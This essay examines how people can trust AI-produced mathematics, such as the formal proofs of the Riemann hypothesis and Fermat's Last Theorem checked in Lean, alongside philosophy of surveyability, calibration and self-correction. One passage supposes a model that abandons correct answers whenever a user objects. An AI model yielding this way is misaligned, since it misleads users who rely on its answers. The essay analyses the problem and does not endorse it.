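The checkers showed that a certain formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Somebody still had to check that this statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described its formalization in Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

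Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. It mentions 1 because the ordinary zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. To accept the statement, a person has to understand details like this and the definition of the zeta function.

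People also had to accept the axioms. The final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is that statements that imply each other count as equal. And people had to trust the checkers, either because they understood the rules or because they knew how many independent programs had agreed.

People didn't have to understand the steps in the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his summary of them in the announcement "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He also wrote that a full written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Among several attempts at a readable account, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy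 hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which people wrote with extensive help from AI. No independent reviewer has checked either in full. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used Claude to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles had already proved. The formal proof took eleven days. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and otherwise only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Teams of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements, and proved them.

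The agents can safely state the intermediate results themselves, because a badly stated one can't make the final theorem false. Either the agents fail to prove it, or they prove it and it doesn't help. A person needs to check only the final statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement involves little more than whole numbers and powers.

### Whether anyone has to survey a proof

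Philosophers began to argue about unreadable proofs after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. A computer had to check well over a thousand cases, too many to go through by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go over the whole argument and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed Appel and Haken's proof in this way. Tymoczko accepted that mathematicians knew the theorem, but thought their knowledge was empirical, like knowledge in physics, because it rested partly on an experiment with a computer.

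Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon proves many results that other mathematicians can check, then announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check. The mathematicians come to use "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko asked how relying on a computer differs from this, and answered that people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

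A language model that gave only its results would be much like Simon. Alpöge and Claude published every step in a form that anyone with a suitable computer can check, so readers have to trust only the checkers, which are far simpler than Claude and have rules that people can read.

Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that surveyability lets people check a proof but isn't part of what makes it a proof, so nothing essential is missing if they can check it another way. This seems right for proofs in a formal language. A person could in principle inspect any of the proof's 17 million lines as easily as a line of Euclid, but there are too many to inspect them all.

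Tyler Burge disputed the claim that knowing a theorem from a computer proof is empirical knowledge. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he argued that a person is entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless there is reason to doubt it. Someone who works through a long proof on paper relies on eyesight to read it and on memory for the earlier steps. Burge thought that eyesight and memory make the reasoning possible but are not evidence for the theorem. Reading a computer's output could play the same role, so a person could know the theorem a priori, meaning that experience is not part of the justification.

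Burge's default trust is of little use with language models, since most users know that fluent output is sometimes false. Mathematicians had reason to doubt even the proof checkers, because people had recently found bugs in them. They responded by running more tests on more machines, which fits Tymoczko's account. But Tymoczko and Burge agree on the main point, that people can know a theorem without surveying its proof. BonJour would say that such people lack insight into the theorem, but he could still accept that they have excellent evidence for it.

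A machine could also find a proof short enough for people to read. Those who followed it could then have the kind of insight BonJour describes, even though none of them had found it.

### Rewording and unfamiliar problems

Most questions, such as whether to take a job or what caused a fever, can't be settled by a proof checker. On these, a model's reliability depends on how it responds to the question as worded. A good reasoner gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question or adds an irrelevant fact, such as that the council repaved the wet streets ten years ago.

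*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many studies in which models failed to reason reliably. The order of the information affected their answers, early figures had too much influence on later estimates, and two logically equivalent questions could get different replies. When models had to recognize that someone held a false belief, small changes in wording sometimes made their performance much worse. The paper traces such biases to three sources: models learn from text by people who have similar biases, their design makes each word depend on the words before it, and further training rewards answers that biased raters like.

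None of these causes is a lack of experience or insight. Consciousness doesn't prevent this kind of error, since people also respond to framing. Many accept the invalid argument about roses and flowers, although they can usually see their mistake when someone explains it. A process that ignores irrelevant features helps, as *modus ponens* does when it matches strings of symbols. But if someone has to translate an ordinary question into symbols first, the wording can still mislead them.

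Asking a question in several wordings and taking the majority answer corrects some of these errors. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on each wording, independently of the other wordings. The majority answer from three wordings will be right 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 of the time, or about 99.3 per cent. Voting does not help a model that gets 95 per cent of questions right on every wording and the other 5 per cent wrong on every wording. That model is perfectly stable across wordings but still makes errors, so stability alone does not ensure reliable reasoning.

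In discussing false beliefs, Song and colleagues name models from GPT-3 to o1-mini, which was already more than two years old by December 2026, so their survey is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does now. The recent proofs don't fit the old complaint that models can only repeat what they have seen, since no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But published proofs are the attempts that passed a check, and they don't show how many others failed.

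Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will go on solving the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. If so, part of the reason may be that mathematical answers are easier to check. A program can make thousands of attempts at a mathematical problem and learn from a fully reliable check of each one, but nobody can hold a wedding thousands of times to test different plans.

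### Confidence and self-correction

When nobody can check an answer, it helps to know how likely it is to be right. A system is *calibrated* if about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are true, and likewise for other levels. Calibration does not require a feeling of certainty, and the anagram experiments showed that such a feeling can come from something unrelated to the claim.

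Training can reward calibration directly. Suppose a system states a probability *p* that its answer is right, and the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it is right and *p*² if it is wrong. If such answers are right a fraction *q* of the time, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*, meaning the system states its true success rate. If training instead gives a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, the system always does better to guess confidently than to leave a blank. Both kinds of training are mechanical, but the first teaches the system to report its success rate accurately, while the second teaches it to guess.

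Even a calibrated system's confidence levels may not be very informative. If a model gets 70 per cent of questions right and assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't help the user decide which answers to trust.

The Riemann hypothesis also illustrates the risk of overconfidence. Mowshowitz reports that shortly before the proof was announced, Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. One surprise can't prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated, since an event with a probability of 0.05 per cent should still happen once in 2,000 cases. But Claude was also very confident that a much higher estimate would be wrong. About five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao, who has as much insight into prime numbers as anyone, had suggested 2050 as the date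 for one.

A system that can detect its own errors can be much more reliable over a long chain of reasoning. If it notices nine out of ten of its errors as it makes them in the chain of 100 steps that are each 99 per cent reliable, and retries those steps, about one accepted step in a thousand is wrong. The chance that the whole chain is right then rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. If it notices one error in five, the chance rises only to 45 per cent. A system that reviews its work the same way it produced it will tend to miss the same mistakes, which is one reason to use an outside check.

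Claude's earlier work on the zeta function includes a good example of self-criticism. In August 2026, after failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it found a weaker result. In the transcript Anthropic published as *How the one-half result was found*, one Claude agent lists the ways its proof could be wrong, beginning with "Too strong to be new". The agent coordinating the work replied that it was starting from the assumption that the proof was wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude then recommended that a human number theorist validate the result, that two of the company's mathematicians examined it, and that a third employee worked with Claude on a formal version, which passed Lean's tests.

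The result held up, but the suspicion was still useful because it led to more checking, and a proof that seems too strong to be new often does contain a mistake. An agent that felt no doubt but responded to the same warning signs would have been just as careful.

### Whether a reasoner has to answer for its conclusions

Self-correction seems to involve more than producing a new answer, and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse has tried to say what. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (2026), he distinguishes having experiences from reflective self-consciousness, in which someone makes up her own mind and can answer for what she believes. She has to be able to:

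1. follow the norms of the practice she is engaged in;
2. commit herself to claims about the present situation;
3. keep those commitments over time;
4. notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence;
5. revise them when they turn out to be mistaken, and want to do so;
6. explain all this to other people when they ask.

Rousse describes someone who sees a food truck close its window as the sky darkens and judges that the truck has closed. If the window opens again, she should withdraw the judgement. A cat that expects food when it hears a tin opener also has experiences, but on Rousse's view it cannot ask whether the sound is a good reason to expect food. He also argues, following Kant, that a person can weigh pieces of evidence against each other only if she brings them together in a single standpoint, as her own thoughts.

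Meeting much of this list would make any system more reliable, and programs can already do parts of it. A program can store its claims, search for conflicts and withdraw a claim when a premise fails. Rousse replies that changing an output is not enough. He says that language models adjust to a conversation with great sophistication, but asks whether a model revises an earlier commitment "because it has been shown to be mistaken" or merely shifts in response to new input.

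Some of that difference can be tested. An experimenter can raise a good objection to one answer and an equally confident but bad objection to another. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, then reverses its answer whenever a user objects. If the user objects every time, it will end up with 10 per cent right. A model that changed its answer only in response to good objections would do much better, and whether it changed an answer would depend on whether that answer was mistaken. It could do this without any felt desire to be right.

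The need for a single standpoint is also less clear than Rousse suggests, at least for reliability. A system does have to bring its evidence together, since it would never conclude that the streets are wet if it kept "it rained" in one place and "if it rained, the streets are wet" in another. But the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked in parallel, and it is hard to say that they shared a single standpoint. They combined their results in a shared set of Lean files, where an agent could use another's theorem only if it fitted the step exactly.

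Rousse is mainly concerned with who can be accountable, and a set of files isn't accountable to anyone. If one of the agents' theorems had turned out to differ from Fermat's, people would have asked Anthropic to explain and correct it. He thinks current systems are very unlikely to have unified experience, but leaves open whether a future design could come close to the abilities on his list.
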